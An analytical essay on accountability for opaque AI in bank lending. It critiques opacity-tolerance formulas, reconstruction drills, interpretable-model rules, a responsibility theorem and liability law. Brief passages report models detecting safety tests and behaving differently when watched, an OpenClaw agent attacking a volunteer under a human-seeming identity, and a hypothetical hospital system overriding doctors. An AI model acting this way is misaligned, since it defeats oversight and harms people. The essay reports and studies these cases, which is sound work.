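The bank could avoid the overlap by counting each item under either opacity or capacity, but not both. Opacity would cover whatever makes a decision hard to retrace however well the bank keeps records, such as the model's complexity, the number of companies involved and the information a vendor withholds. Capacity would cover logs, stored versions, staff and rights of access. Most of what García-Maceiras calls process opacity would then fall under capacity.

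Drills do not measure capacity separately from opacity either, since a bank may succeed because it has excellent records or because its model is a simple points table. A bank that used its drill results to measure capacity and then compared them with opacity would therefore count opacity twice. This makes drills awkward inputs for his scheme, but they directly measure whether the bank can reconstruct the decision, which is what a court or supervisor wants to know.

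### Gaming the indicators

Once a supervisor watches an indicator, banks have a reason to improve it without improving what it measures. García-Maceiras expects some to pile up documents, which he calls "formalism", or to assign responsibilities on paper that nobody takes on in practice. A bank could also reduce its count of missing fields by having software enter "standard authority" wherever the clerk's permission is unknown. The ECB found that some banks had set the tolerance levels for their data-quality indicators arbitrarily, which need not involve any intent to deceive.

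García-Maceiras replies that drills must override paper indicators, so a bank that cannot reconstruct decisions under realistic conditions has exceeded its tolerance for opacity even if its documents look adequate. This is his best safeguard, because a bank cannot make up for a failed drill with more paperwork. But he does not say how many failed drills put a bank over its tolerance, and a few successes would not justify ignoring bad indicators. A bank that passes 20 drills but keeps no log of what its clerks opened still has a serious gap.

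Banks can also game drills by rehearsing, appointing a friendly examiner, or abandoning a drill that is going badly and leaving it out of the results. An examiner from outside the department should choose and score the cases, and the bank should report every drill it started. Internal audit could take the examiner's role, as it did for the ECB, though an outside auditor would have less reason to be lenient.

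The examiner could also plant a test case, such as an application with two payslips in a format that the conversion software is known to misread, and ask the team months later to explain the refusal. Since the examiner knows what went wrong, they would recognize a plausible but false explanation. The bank would have to keep such applications out of its real lending data and could run only a few.

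## Setting a threshold for acceptable opacity

After running its drills, a bank must still decide how many failures to accept and whether some systems should not be used at all. García-Maceiras proposes settling this with a limit on opacity, which he calls Tolerance for Opacity. He defines it as the "maximum aggregate level of institutional opacity" a bank can carry without materially impairing its ability to reconstruct decisions under scrutiny.

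The limit differs between banks, because one with good logs and skilled staff can safely run a more complex model. It also moves as models, controls and regulators' expectations change. He intends it as a boundary and warns banks not to treat it as a score to maximise or minimise.

### The two formulas

The main text of his paper has the condition

O ≤ RC / f(FC),

and the appendix has

IRC ≥ AIO × FC.

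The symbols are:

- **O** and **AIO**: aggregate opacity, which combines model, process and accountability opacity.
- **RC** and **IRC**: the bank's capacity to reconstruct decisions.
- **FC**: functional criticality, or how much depends on the function. It is higher for systems that affect a bank's capital, its liquidity or legally significant decisions, such as refusing a loan.
- **f(FC)**: an unspecified function that turns criticality into a number to divide by. The appendix also uses *f* for the unrelated function that combines the three kinds of opacity.

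Multiplying both sides of the main formula by f(FC) gives O × f(FC) ≤ RC, which matches the appendix formula if f(FC) = FC. With another function, the two can disagree. Suppose opacity is 2.5, capacity is 3 and criticality is 1.1. The appendix formula gives 2.5 × 1.1 = 2.75, which passes because it is below the capacity of 3. If f(FC) = FC², the main formula gives 2.5 × 1.21 = 3.03, which fails.

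Both formulas also need the same figure for capacity. The stress coefficient (RSC), which lowers capacity after poor drills, appears only in the appendix. García-Maceiras does not rewrite the condition to include it, but presumably means IRC − RSC ≥ AIO × FC.

The right-hand side of the main formula is the tolerance. With a capacity of 3 and f(FC) = 1.2, a bank could accept opacity of up to 2.5. Elsewhere he instead describes the tolerance as a maximum ratio of opacity to capacity. Under the formula that ratio is 1/f(FC), so every bank would have the same tolerance for a function of the same criticality. This conflicts with his statement that tolerance is specific to each institution, so it makes more sense to read the tolerance as a level of opacity.

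### Zones and the ceiling

He also draws a map with opacity on one axis and capacity on the other, divided into three zones:

- In the **stable** zone, capacity comfortably exceeds opacity. The bank could retrace the refusal of 3 March 2025 in a reasonable time and answer a supervisor coherently.
- In the **fragile** zone, opacity is close to the limit. The bank can still reconstruct decisions, but slowly and with the help of a few specialists, and supervisors have to keep asking for clarification. It may not have broken any rule.
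- In the **impaired** zone, opacity exceeds capacity. The bank can't reliably retrace particular decisions or say who answers for them.

The formulas locate only the border of the impaired zone. García-Maceiras does not specify how much spare capacity is comfortable.

In a footnote he describes an alternative map with four quadrants, where low opacity combined with low capacity may point to administrative negligence. His formula could pass a bank in that quadrant, because a bank that scores 1 for opacity, capacity and criticality meets the condition (1 ≤ 1). His double counting partly hides this problem, because poor records also raise process opacity. A supervisor who removed the double counting would need to require a minimum level of capacity.

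He argues that no amount of capacity can make up for opacity in the most critical functions. In the main text he writes that any opacity in such a function may become intolerable, but in the appendix he allows it up to a ceiling. He does not name the functions or say how high the ceiling is.

The ceiling is a separate rule that needs no capacity score. It does not follow from the formulas, because a large enough capacity satisfies them at any finite criticality. If capacity is scored on a bounded scale, however, the formulas also create an unintended ceiling. For example, if capacity cannot exceed 5, a function with a criticality of 2 is never allowed an opacity above 2.5, however good the bank's records are.

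### A worked example

Suppose an examiner scores the bank's lending system from 1 to 5, giving it 4 for model opacity, 2 for process opacity, 2 for accountability opacity and 3 for capacity. The verdict depends on how the bank combines the opacity scores and which numbers stand for the five grades.

| Method | Combined opacity | At criticality 1.1 | At criticality 1.2 | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
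| Average | 2.67 | 2.93, pass | 3.2, fail | 3 |
| Highest score | 4 | 4.4, fail | 4.8, fail | 3 |
| Average after cubing every score | 26.7 | 29.3, fail | 32, fail | 27 |

The bank is the same in every row, but with averages it passes or fails depending on whether someone sets criticality at 1.1 or 1.2. García-Maceiras provides no way to choose between the two values.

He also doesn't provide a way to combine the scores. He holds that moderate opacity in all three places may be worse than high opacity in one, so scores of 3, 3 and 3 may be worse than 5, 1 and 1. Taking the highest score would rank the second case as worse. Taking the average would match his ranking, but it lets low scores offset a very high one, and he warns that such compensation has limits.

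The cubed scores are as legitimate as the original ones because the scores are ordinal, which means that they record only an order. A 4 means "more opaque than a 3", but nobody has established that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 1 to 2. The labels 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 therefore express the same judgements as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

If relabelling the scores can turn a pass into a fail, the examiner's judgements did not determine the verdict. Averaging relies on the distances between scores and multiplying relies on their ratios, but ordinal scores have neither. Using the highest score instead of the average still leaves the multiplication. With an opacity of 4, a capacity of 5 and a criticality of 1.3, the bank fails on the original scores (4 × 1.3 = 5.2, above 5) but passes when opacity and capacity are cubed (64 × 1.3 = 83.2, below 125).

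Some comparisons hold whatever numbers are used as labels. If a supervisor has rejected one system, then another that is at least as opaque in all three respects and at least as critical, at a bank with no more capacity, should fail too. This follows from the sensible idea behind the formulas that more opaque and more critical systems need more capacity. It leaves many cases undecided, such as a more opaque system at a more capable bank.

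García-Maceiras says the formulas are illustrative and not mathematically precise, so he might accept much of this criticism. But he also presents tolerance as a formal variable that makes "quantitative calibration" possible, and ordinal scores cannot support such calibration. The broad bands he prefers don't solve the problem, because "low", "medium" and "high" are ordinal too.

### Whether opacity and capacity share a unit

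Capital rules can require a bank to hold capital worth at least a set share of its risk-weighted assets because both are amounts of money. Opacity and capacity have no common unit, so an opacity of 3 cannot be compared with a capacity of 3.

García-Maceiras comes close to giving opacity and capacity a common unit when he writes that growing opacity increases the effort needed to keep decisions reconstructible. A bank could measure opacity as the hours of work a reconstruction takes, and capacity as the hours its staff can spend before the deadline. The inequality would then have a definite meaning, but it would also be a time limit, which the bank could test directly without scoring opacity or capacity.

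### Whether the definition is circular

He defines opacity as lost reconstructibility, so his tolerance is the largest loss of reconstructibility that does not materially reduce reconstructibility. This definition does not help a supervisor because it is circular.

His reply, that capacity can change independently of opacity, works if opacity means the obstacles to reconstruction. The theory then predicts that if two banks have equal capacity, the one facing more obstacles will fail more drills. This prediction could be false, and he reports no test of it.

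Even on that reading, the formula adds little, because García-Maceiras lets a failed drill override a passing result. It would be most useful before a bank launches a system, when there are no past decisions to reconstruct. But it would then have to predict failures, and he says the threshold is not a predictive metric.

### Whether reconstruction fails abruptly

García-Maceiras warns in the abstract that reconstructibility may degrade "abruptly" as opacity nears the limit. He later writes that good governance absorbs extra opacity up to a point, after which a little more does disproportionate damage. But he also denies that the threshold marks a sudden collapse and says his map shows gradual degradation. He has no data for either claim and describes the framework as "logic-driven rather than empirical".

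The nearest evidence comes from the QuantHarness experiment, in which recovering 43.2% of the evidence did not allow a single replay. But the experiment compared different ways of storing records and did not increase opacity step by step, so it does not show where a tipping point would be.

A simple calculation shows when a tipping point is plausible. Suppose a reconstruction fails if any of 13 records is missing, and the bank is equally likely to find each copy of each record, independently of the others.

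| Chance of finding any one copy | Successful reconstructions, one copy of each record | Successful reconstructions, two copies of each record |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 88% | 99.9% |
| 95% | 51% | 97% |
| 90% | 25% | 88% |
| 80% | 5% | 59% |
| 70% | 1% | 29% |

With two copies, small losses hardly matter at first, and then success falls quickly. This resembles the pattern he describes, though there is no single point at which success collapses. With one copy, the earliest losses reduce success the most. His account therefore fits a bank with backups and staff who can stand in for each other. A bank without them might wrongly assume that it can safely tolerate a little more opacity.

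A single event can cause an abrupt failure even when opacity is low. If the bank overwrites its March 2025 scoring model at the next retraining, it immediately loses the ability to replay any decision made with that version.

### Pass rates and time limits

A supervisor could instead require the bank to show, with 95% confidence, that it can reconstruct at least 95% of its refusals. That takes 59 random drills without a failure. For a more critical function, the supervisor could raise the share to 99%, which takes 299 drills without a failure.

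Choosing between 95% and 99% is as much a matter of judgement as choosing between a criticality of 1.1 and 1.2, but everyone can see what the percentages mean. Out of 10,000 refusals, the bank could be unable to account for up to 500 at the 95% threshold, or up to 100 at 99%.

A maximum reconstruction time works best as a condition for passing a drill. If it were the only requirement, a bank could meet it by producing a poor reconstruction quickly. The limit should match the deadline the bank would face in practice.

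Both rules depend on what counts as a reconstruction. If a bank only has to show which version of the algorithm returned which score, it could pass every drill without being able to explain a single refusal. Each rule should list what a reconstruction must contain, including any changes the bank tested that would have reversed the decision.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Another approach is to restrict which models an institution may use. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) considers a rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. She defines a black box as a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that its owner keeps secret. An interpretable model is one whose form people can follow, such as a short list of rules or a points table.

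Rudin argues that interpretable models are often as accurate as opaque ones on data organised into meaningful columns, such as income and debts, though many people assume otherwise. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to assess the risk of reoffending from more than 130 factors. On data from one Florida county, three rules based on age, sex and previous offences were about as accurate as COMPAS.

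She also argues that explanations cannot make a black box acceptable. An explanation that matched the model in every case could replace the model, but one that matches in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the person reading it may not know whether their case is one of those.

Fewer inputs also leave fewer places for mistakes, which matters for reconstruction. If staff mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one error, while a form with four has a 4% chance.

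Rudin also offers a weaker rule, which would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates a stricter version, which would require the deployer to prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. According to that paper, black boxes would then rarely if ever be used for high-stakes decisions, which is plausible because it is extremely hard to prove that nobody could build such a model.

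Her rule would also apply to a simple model that a vendor keeps secret, which is the kind of deliberate opacity Cofone and Strandburg want regulators to examine. Under García-Maceiras's formula, a bank with enough capacity could keep such a model secret.

### How much accuracy a lender would give up

Rudin mentions credit scoring only as a possible case for the ban. Whether it qualifies depends on how much accuracy lenders would lose. Researchers usually measure accuracy by the AUC, which for loans is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

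*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) compared models on 13 real datasets. Four kinds of black-box model averaged 0.917. An additive model, which gives each input its own curve and adds up the results, scored 0.900, and a linear model scored 0.883. The differences are small but larger than the margins of error.

Results for credit scoring are mixed. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 comparison of 41 methods, in which models that combine many smaller ones improved AUC by 0.03 to 0.05 over the field's usual baseline. By contrast, Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, found that interpretable models with only ten inputs performed about as well as a black box on data from the American lender LendingClub. They used the black box to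 choose those inputs, so it was still useful during development.

A small average loss in accuracy can hide larger effects on individuals. De Haro Rodríguez and Alonso, in *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*, describe a study of LendingClub data that forced a complex model to follow financial common sense, for example by never treating a higher income as a greater risk. Accuracy fell only in the second decimal place, but individual scores moved towards the average. Some safe borrowers, often younger people with higher incomes, looked riskier, while some people who later defaulted looked safer.

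Rudin's rule also needs a threshold, because someone has to decide how small a difference in performance counts as equal. But that threshold applies to two models scored on the same measure, and García-Maceiras's formula cannot put opacity and capacity on the same measure.

Financial regulators are considering softer limits on opacity. In *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) suggest that developers should have to justify choosing a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones in various scenarios. Regulators could then grant a waiver if the complex model is clearly and significantly better and falls only a little short of the explainability standard. In return, the bank would accept safeguards such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and automatic shutoffs for extreme conditions.

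When models help set a bank's minimum capital, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would consider limiting the models to certain types of risk or setting a floor below which they cannot push the requirement. A floor limits the damage an opaque model can do, even if nobody has measured how opaque it is. The bank in the loan case could similarly require a clerk to check the income figures against the payslips before a summary can count against an applicant.

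### Reduce, bound, then delegate

Herrera and Calderón (2025), in *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*, propose a sequence of steps called LoBOX, which has no numerical threshold:

1. **Reduce** accidental opacity, such as missing documentation, unclear letters and unnecessary secrecy.
2. **Bound** the opacity that comes from the model's complexity, by using explanation tools and setting conditions for when staff may rely on the model.
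3. **Delegate** trust to institutions, such as auditors and appeal bodies, where people still cannot understand the model.

Complaints and audits can send a system back to an earlier step. Unlike a single opacity score, the sequence does not let good oversight excuse a bank from fixing its records. A bank might still present avoidable opacity as irreducible, so someone outside it should check. But complexity does limit how far opacity can be reduced. Herrera, Gama and colleagues (2026), in *From Apophatic Interpretability to Accountable Explainability*, argue that people may be unable to form a stable understanding of a model even when it is fully specified and involves no randomness.

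Herrera and Calderón apply LoBOX to an imagined group of banks that use a deep learning model for loans. Similar applicants get very different explanations, and the model disadvantages marginalised groups in ways that nobody can trace to one variable. The regulator therefore requires public figures on approval rates, a review board, audits with synthetic data, an ombudsperson for applicants, and new certification before any model update. If these measures keep revealing unfairness, the banks must retrain or redesign the model.

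These measures are useful, but they do not replace reconstruction. An ombudsperson who receives the complaint of May 2026 still needs the summary, the score and the clerk's record from March 2025. Herrera and Calderón don't specify how bad the findings must be before a bank has to withdraw a model, and they acknowledge that the framework is not yet fully operational.

| Rule | What someone must decide in advance | What it can miss |
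|---|---|---|
| Drill pass rate | The rate, the confidence level and what counts as a reconstruction | Rare kinds of decision, and systems with no past decisions |
| Maximum time | The deadline | Poor reconstructions that finish on time |
| Ban where an interpretable model does equally well | The high-stakes uses, and how small a difference counts as equal | Lost records, and mistakes outside the model |
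| LoBOX | Which opacity is avoidable, and when to redesign | Systems that stay in use because nobody set a stopping point |

### Two rules applied to the loan

Suppose a supervisor requires the bank to reconstruct 95% of the refusals it made before the change of vendor, each within a month. An examiner draws 59 of them at random. The team reconstructs 57 but not the other two, because the former vendor deleted the summaries and the bank kept no copies. With two failures in 59, the true failure rate could be as high as about 10%, above the 5% allowed, so the bank fails the test.

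The bank cannot recover those summaries, but it can search for other refusals with the same gap and offer those applicants a new assessment based on their original documents. It should also stop using the language model in refusals until drills on newer decisions succeed. With averaged scores and a criticality of 1.1, the formula would have produced an adjusted opacity of 2.93, just inside the limit of 3, which would have given the bank much less to act on.

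To apply Rudin's rule, the bank builds a points table from the same lending data and tests both models on loans that neither was trained on. Suppose the current model has an AUC of 0.79 and the points table 0.78. If the supervisor counts models within 0.02 of each other as equal, the bank must switch to the points table. If the limit is 0.005, the bank may keep the current model.

A points table would make refusals easier to explain and check, but it would not have corrected this one. The conversion software missed the second income, so any scoring model would have received €2,400 instead of €3,000.

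The rule is harder to apply to the language model, because payslips are not tabular data. The bank could still ask whether it needs the model. Applicants could enter each source of income on a form, and a clerk could check the entries against the payslips. If that worked as well as the model's summaries, the form would be preferable under the reasoning behind the ban.

If the supervisor could adopt only one of these rules, the drill requirement would be the better choice, because it covers the vendor, the clerk and the records as well as the scoring model. But a drill detects problems only after the bank has refused people. Comparing the models before launch would cost the bank little and could keep an unnecessarily opaque one out of use.

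## Whether better reconstruction is always enough

A rule based on drills rests on the assumption that once a bank can show how it reached a refusal, a court can decide who should answer for it. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) argue in *The Accountability Horizon* that for some combinations of people and AI agents, nobody can decide this fairly, however good the records are. Their theorem limits how autonomous AI agents may be, while García-Maceiras's Tolerance for Opacity, published two months earlier, limits how opaque a bank's systems may be.

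The worry goes back at least to 2004, when Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) explains that a machine that learns may act in ways its manufacturer could not foresee and its user could not control, so it seems unfair to blame either. Tibebu and Shemtaga give the example of a hospital system that moves ventilators between patients against the doctors' instructions. If a patient dies, the cause may be a decision that the doctors did not make and the developer did not foresee. Some philosophers, such as Königs, doubt that the gap is a real problem.

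### Four axioms and a threshold

Tibebu and Shemtaga model a group of people and AI agents who influence each other. They hold that a legitimate division of responsibility for an outcome must satisfy four axioms:

- **Attributability:** only participants whose actions affected the outcome can bear responsibility for it.
- **Foreseeability bound:** nobody's share can exceed the probability of the outcome, given their own action and what they knew at the time.
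- **Non-vacuity:** at least one participant's share reaches a set minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 100%.

The theorem also uses a measure of how independent an AI agent is. Executive autonomy is the proportion of the agent's actions that fall outside what its human supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy is the proportion of the information in its beliefs that the supervisor's beliefs do not reveal. Compound autonomy is the product of the two, and if there are several AI agents, the theorem uses the lowest product.

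The theorem's last requirement is a feedback loop in which a person and an AI agent each respond to what the other does. The refusal of 3 March 2025 had no such loop because the clerk sent nothing back to the language model, so the theorem does not cover it. A loop would exist if the clerk questioned an AI agent, the agent revised its recommendation, and the clerk reacted to the revision.

The threshold for compound autonomy is

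1 − 1/|C_min|,

where C_min is the smallest loop that includes at least one person and one AI agent, and |C_min| is the number of participants in it, counting people and machines together. For the clerk and the agent, |C_min| is 2 and the threshold is 0.5. If the agent has an executive autonomy of 0.8 and an epistemic autonomy of 0.7, its compound autonomy is 0.56, which is over the threshold.

An executive autonomy of 0.8 is extreme, because the agent would take four out of five actions without the supervisor's approval. In Tibebu and Shemtaga's hospital example, compound autonomy is 0.175 against a threshold of 0.667. A group of trading agents comes closer, at 0.621, and exceeds the threshold only after Tibebu and Shemtaga raise its autonomy to 0.7. Their third example, a government office where officials review everything the AI produces, has no loop.

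### Why the axioms conflict

With a compound autonomy of 0.56, more than half of the agent's behaviour is its own and rests on beliefs that nobody else shares. Tibebu and Shemtaga infer that no participant can foresee the loop's outcome with a probability above 1 − 0.56 = 0.44. The conflict then follows in four steps:

1. Choose an outcome that only the clerk and the agent affect. By attributability, only they can bear responsibility for it.
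2. By the foreseeability bound, each can bear at most 0.44.
3. Together they can bear at most 0.88.
4. Completeness requires 1, so 0.12 of the responsibility has nowhere to go.

For a loop of *n* participants with compound autonomy Λ, the shares can add up to 1 only if *n*(1 − Λ) ≥ 1, or equivalently Λ ≤ 1 − 1/*n*. This conflict does not depend on non-vacuity.

If the bank sends every message through a second clerk, the loop has three participants, the formula's threshold rises to 0.667, and an autonomy of 0.56 becomes acceptable. This is odd, because dividing a decision among more people usually makes it harder to find someone who will answer for it.

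### Whether audit and transparency could help

Tibebu and Shemtaga say that audits cannot resolve the conflict because they do not change what anyone could foresee at the time. This is true of a single past decision, since even a perfect reconstruction in May 2026 would not change what the clerk could foresee in March 2025. But a reconstruction can improve foresight about later decisions. Once the bank learns that its software misses second payslips, it can expect the same mistake again.

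Transparency can help even on their own account. If the supervisor understood the agent better and the agent's epistemic autonomy fell from 0.7 to 0.6, compound autonomy would be 0.48, below the threshold. They accept this but count it as a reduction in autonomy, so their claim that transparency cannot help "at a fixed autonomy level" is largely true by definition.

### Foresight is not probability

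The algebra is correct, but the foreseeability bound is a poor account of responsibility. Suppose tests had shown that the language model omits an income in 3% of files, and neither the clerk nor the vendor could have known more about this applicant's file. Under the bound, each could bear at most 3% of the responsibility for the omission. Even if we assigned the model another 3%, 91% would remain unassigned, although the case involves no feedback loop or unusual autonomy.

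This contradicts Tibebu and Shemtaga's claim that one-way systems always allow a legitimate division. Their proof assumes that the participants' foresight adds up to at least 100%, which is often false for rare mistakes.

Common outcomes cause the opposite problem. If the clerk and the agent together refuse 95% of applicants, the clerk can foresee a refusal with about 95% probability without understanding the agent. The limit under the theorem would be 0.44. One formula in the appendix accounts for how common the outcome is, but the final limit does not. The threshold therefore does not reliably separate cases where someone can answer from cases where nobody can.

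The simulations do not address these objections. Tibebu and Shemtaga generated 3,000 random collectives, each with five people and five AI agents, and found unassigned responsibility in exactly those that the theorem predicted. But they calculated the unassigned share as 1 − *n*(1 − Λ), which is positive exactly when autonomy exceeds the threshold, so the result could not have come out differently. They say that the experiments check internal consistency and that the next step is to measure autonomy in real deployments. Small measurement errors would matter. If both autonomy figures in the example were 0.05 too high, the true product would be 0.49, just under the threshold.

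### Liability without foresight

The foreseeability bound resembles negligence law, under which people are generally liable for foreseeable harm that they failed to take reasonable care to prevent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that this standard is hard to apply to AI agents, which may make hundreds of decisions after one instruction, but should become easier to apply as their typical failures become known. Even negligence law does not cap a person's responsibility at the probability of the harm. If a 3% chance of missing an income is reason enough to check the payslips, a bank that did not check them could be fully liable.

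Other legal doctrines assign liability without asking whether the person who pays could foresee the particular harm:

- **Strict liability** does not depend on fault. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes producers of software liable for defects, including those that arise from learning after deployment.
- **Vicarious liability** makes an employer answer for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work.
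- **Joint liability** can let a victim recover the whole loss from any one of several defendants, who then settle the shares among themselves.

Tibebu and Shemtaga cite joint liability to support completeness, but joint liability also lets a court make one defendant pay for far more than that defendant could foresee.

These doctrines show that the law can fill the gap, but existing law does not always do so. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), the EU directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It does not cover the purely financial loss from a refused loan. Vicarious liability could make the bank liable for its clerk's actions, but *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that the doctrine is hard to apply to an AI agent, which is not a legal person. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes strict liability for companies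 that deploy AI agents as an open question.

California has taken a narrower step. Under section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule does not create strict liability, because the defendant can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability.

Reconstruction still matters under these rules. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes dividing liability according to how a person and an AI system planned an action together. This works best when a court can reconstruct their interaction, and the paper acknowledges that strict liability compensates victims better when the evidence to do so is unavailable. The EU directive lets a court presume a defect if the defendant withholds technical evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose, which gives companies a reason to keep such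 evidence.

If the bank pays compensation under strict liability, that does not settle who did wrong or whether anyone deserves blame. John Danaher calls one version of this problem a "retribution gap".

### Sharing responsibility within a group

Tibebu and Shemtaga propose assigning responsibility to coalitions as well as individuals. In the loan example, the clerk and the agent could each bear 0.44 of the responsibility and share the remaining 0.12. They leave the details to a later paper but suggest tools such as the Shapley value, the averaging method behind SHAP.

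Suppose the risk of a wrongful refusal rises by 10 percentage points if only the clerk takes part, by 20 if only the agent does, and by 60 if both do. Averaging over the two orders in which they could join gives:

- clerk: ½ [10 + (60 − 20)] = 25 points
- agent: ½ [20 + (60 − 10)] = 35 points

The agent's share is 35/60, or 58%, which exceeds the foreseeability bound of 44%. The Shapley value therefore avoids the theorem only if we drop that bound. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) develops a Shapley method for groups of agents in which responsibility reflects each agent's contribution.

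Somebody also has to answer for the agent's 58%. The theorem counts only individual people and AI agents as participants, so it leaves out the bank. This is a serious omission, because the bank chose the agent, set its permissions and assigned the clerk to work with it. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) instead traces each component's contribution to the harm and assigns it to the party behind that component, such as the vendor or the bank. That calculation needs records of what each component did, and someone still has to choose and justify the weights.

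### Kroll's case against inscrutability

*The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) rejects the idea that institutions must sometimes accept systems that nobody can understand. People build a system for a purpose and decide it is good enough to use, so they can explain that decision. They can also test its inputs, outputs and effects, even if they cannot follow every calculation. On this view, a system is opaque to the people it affects mainly because those who control it have the power to keep it that way.

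He also objects to treating harmful results as unforeseeable, because this excuses failures in advance. Doctors cannot foresee every outcome, but we still hold them to a standard of care. The bank could not have known that the model would miss this applicant's second income, but it could have measured how often the model misses incomes and decided whether that error rate was acceptable.

This is a better account of foresight than the theorem's, but Kroll's argument also has limits. He says that computers are deterministic, that engineers can make any system reproducible, and that failing to do so when it matters is malpractice. Suzuki's exact replays support this for a bank that runs its own model. A bank that rents a model may be unable to replay its decisions exactly, although Kroll could reply that the bank chose the vendor.

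Kroll's conclusion that no system is wholly inscrutable also doesn't mean that every decision can be explained. The bank may understand the model's purpose, know its error rate and replay its output, yet still be unable to explain why the model ignored one payslip. Kroll accepts this and would rather institutions document and test their systems than explain each output. He doubts that an individual right to explanation is a remedy, partly because it misses unfairness between groups. But testing for group effects would not tell this applicant that the bank had used the wrong income.

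### When nobody can take the blame

In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) ask when accountability is impossible "regardless of effort". They analysed 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, of whom 13 had technical backgrounds, seven legal and seven sociotechnical. They had conducted the interviews for a broader project on accountability, and one researcher coded all the transcripts.

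They identified 20 conditions in nine categories. Some concern the institution, such as responsibility spread over several companies or a manager who is responsible on paper but has no power to intervene. Others concern the technology, such as decisions that nobody can trace, or people's behavior, such as blaming the machine or putting profit first. Conditions can reinforce each other. For instance, a long supply chain makes a decision harder to trace and gives each company someone else to blame.

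The interviews revealed that practitioners often did not know about the accountability standards that applied to them, or had no contact with those standards. The researchers assigned 20 interview passages to this theme and none from the 15 papers. These counts do not show how common the problem is.

They then turned the conditions into 20 questions and applied them to OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents. After a volunteer rejected an OpenClaw agent's contribution to a widely used programming library, the agent published a personal attack on the volunteer. The agent used an identity that seemed human, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. The researchers found 17 of the 20 conditions present. They used only three public sources and acknowledge that choosing such an autonomous system may explain the high count.

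The phrase "regardless of effort" overstates what they found. They place the conditions on a scale and say existing measures could fix some of them, while new rules or incentives could fix most of the others. In the OpenClaw case, there might have been someone to hold responsible if the operator had been required to register.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that no reform can fix an AI system's inability to experience punishment or remorse. This worsens the problem the theorem describes, because the theorem allows machines to bear part of the responsibility. If only people can bear it and the loop contains one clerk, the clerk would need a share of 100%, but the foreseeability bound rules this out whenever compound autonomy is above zero. Nguyen and colleagues suggest assigning liability to people regardless of fault, or restricting such systems. In the loan example, the applicant can sue the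 bank, which is an identifiable company, so the machine's inability to feel remorse need not leave the applicant without a remedy.

### When systems outstrip their overseers

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) is more pessimistic than Kroll about what overseers can learn. He distinguishes six forms of opacity and argues that disclosure works against only some of them. The table adds a banking example for each of the six.

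| Form of opacity | Example in a bank | Does disclosure help? |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | The vendor keeps a simple scoring model secret | Yes |
| Complexity | There are too many systems for the supervisor to review | Partly |
| Regulatory | A technical committee turns "fairness" into a numerical test | Partly, if the committee works openly |
| Epistemic | Tests can show that a model misreads payslips, but not that it never will | No |
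| Adversarial | A model behaves differently when it detects a test | No |
| Self-referential | The bank designs, runs and marks its own drills | No |

The last form needs an outside examiner, which is an ordinary institutional reform. Adversarial opacity is harder to address. Rost cites research in which frontier models detected safety evaluations with nearly 80% accuracy. This threatens tests that use artificial cases more than it threatens the loan record, because the stored summary predates the dispute and a replay with exactly the same input gives the model no new sign that it is being tested.

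Rost rated six existing or proposed ways of overseeing AI on six criteria, including accountability and whether affected people can challenge decisions. The ratings did not consistently worsen as systems became more capable. He found strain or failure on three criteria for American sentencing tools, but on only one for the US regulator of medical devices, which has stronger legal powers and oversees more sophisticated systems. AI companies' voluntary commitments did badly on all six, but they combine the most capable systems with the weakest institutions. Rost made every rating himself and presents the patterns as hypotheses.

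His companion paper, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), considers a future superintelligent system with authority over people. Legislators can hold a central bank to account because they can see whether it meets its inflation target, question its leaders and replace them. If one check is weak, the others may still work. Rost argues that these checks would fail together for a system far more capable than its overseers, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge the system's performance for themselves. He distinguishes opacity, which better tools might reduce, from incomprehensibility, where people could see all the reasoning and still not follow it.

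The loan decision is far from that point. Anyone can compare a summary with two payslips, even if nobody understands the model that wrote the summary. Rost's argument would matter more for a decision where nobody at the bank or the court could understand either the facts or the reasoning.

### Disagreements about facts and about responsibility

Better records can settle whether the summary omitted the second income, whether the clerk opened the payslips, and what the bank's tests had shown by March 2025. They can also show whether a person and an AI agent were in a feedback loop. Part of the dispute between Kroll and Rost is also factual, and researchers could test it by giving outside examiners full access to a system and measuring how well they predict its behaviour in normal use.

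Legislators and courts have to decide whether people may have to answer for more than they foresaw, whether every part of the responsibility must fall to someone, and who takes the machine's share. No record can settle these questions. The theorem mainly concerns them, because the conflict it describes disappears once the law drops the foreseeability bound.

Foreseeability raises both kinds of question. It is a question of fact whether the bank knew that its model left out incomes in 3% of files, but whether it should have run the tests that would have revealed this depends on the standard of care.

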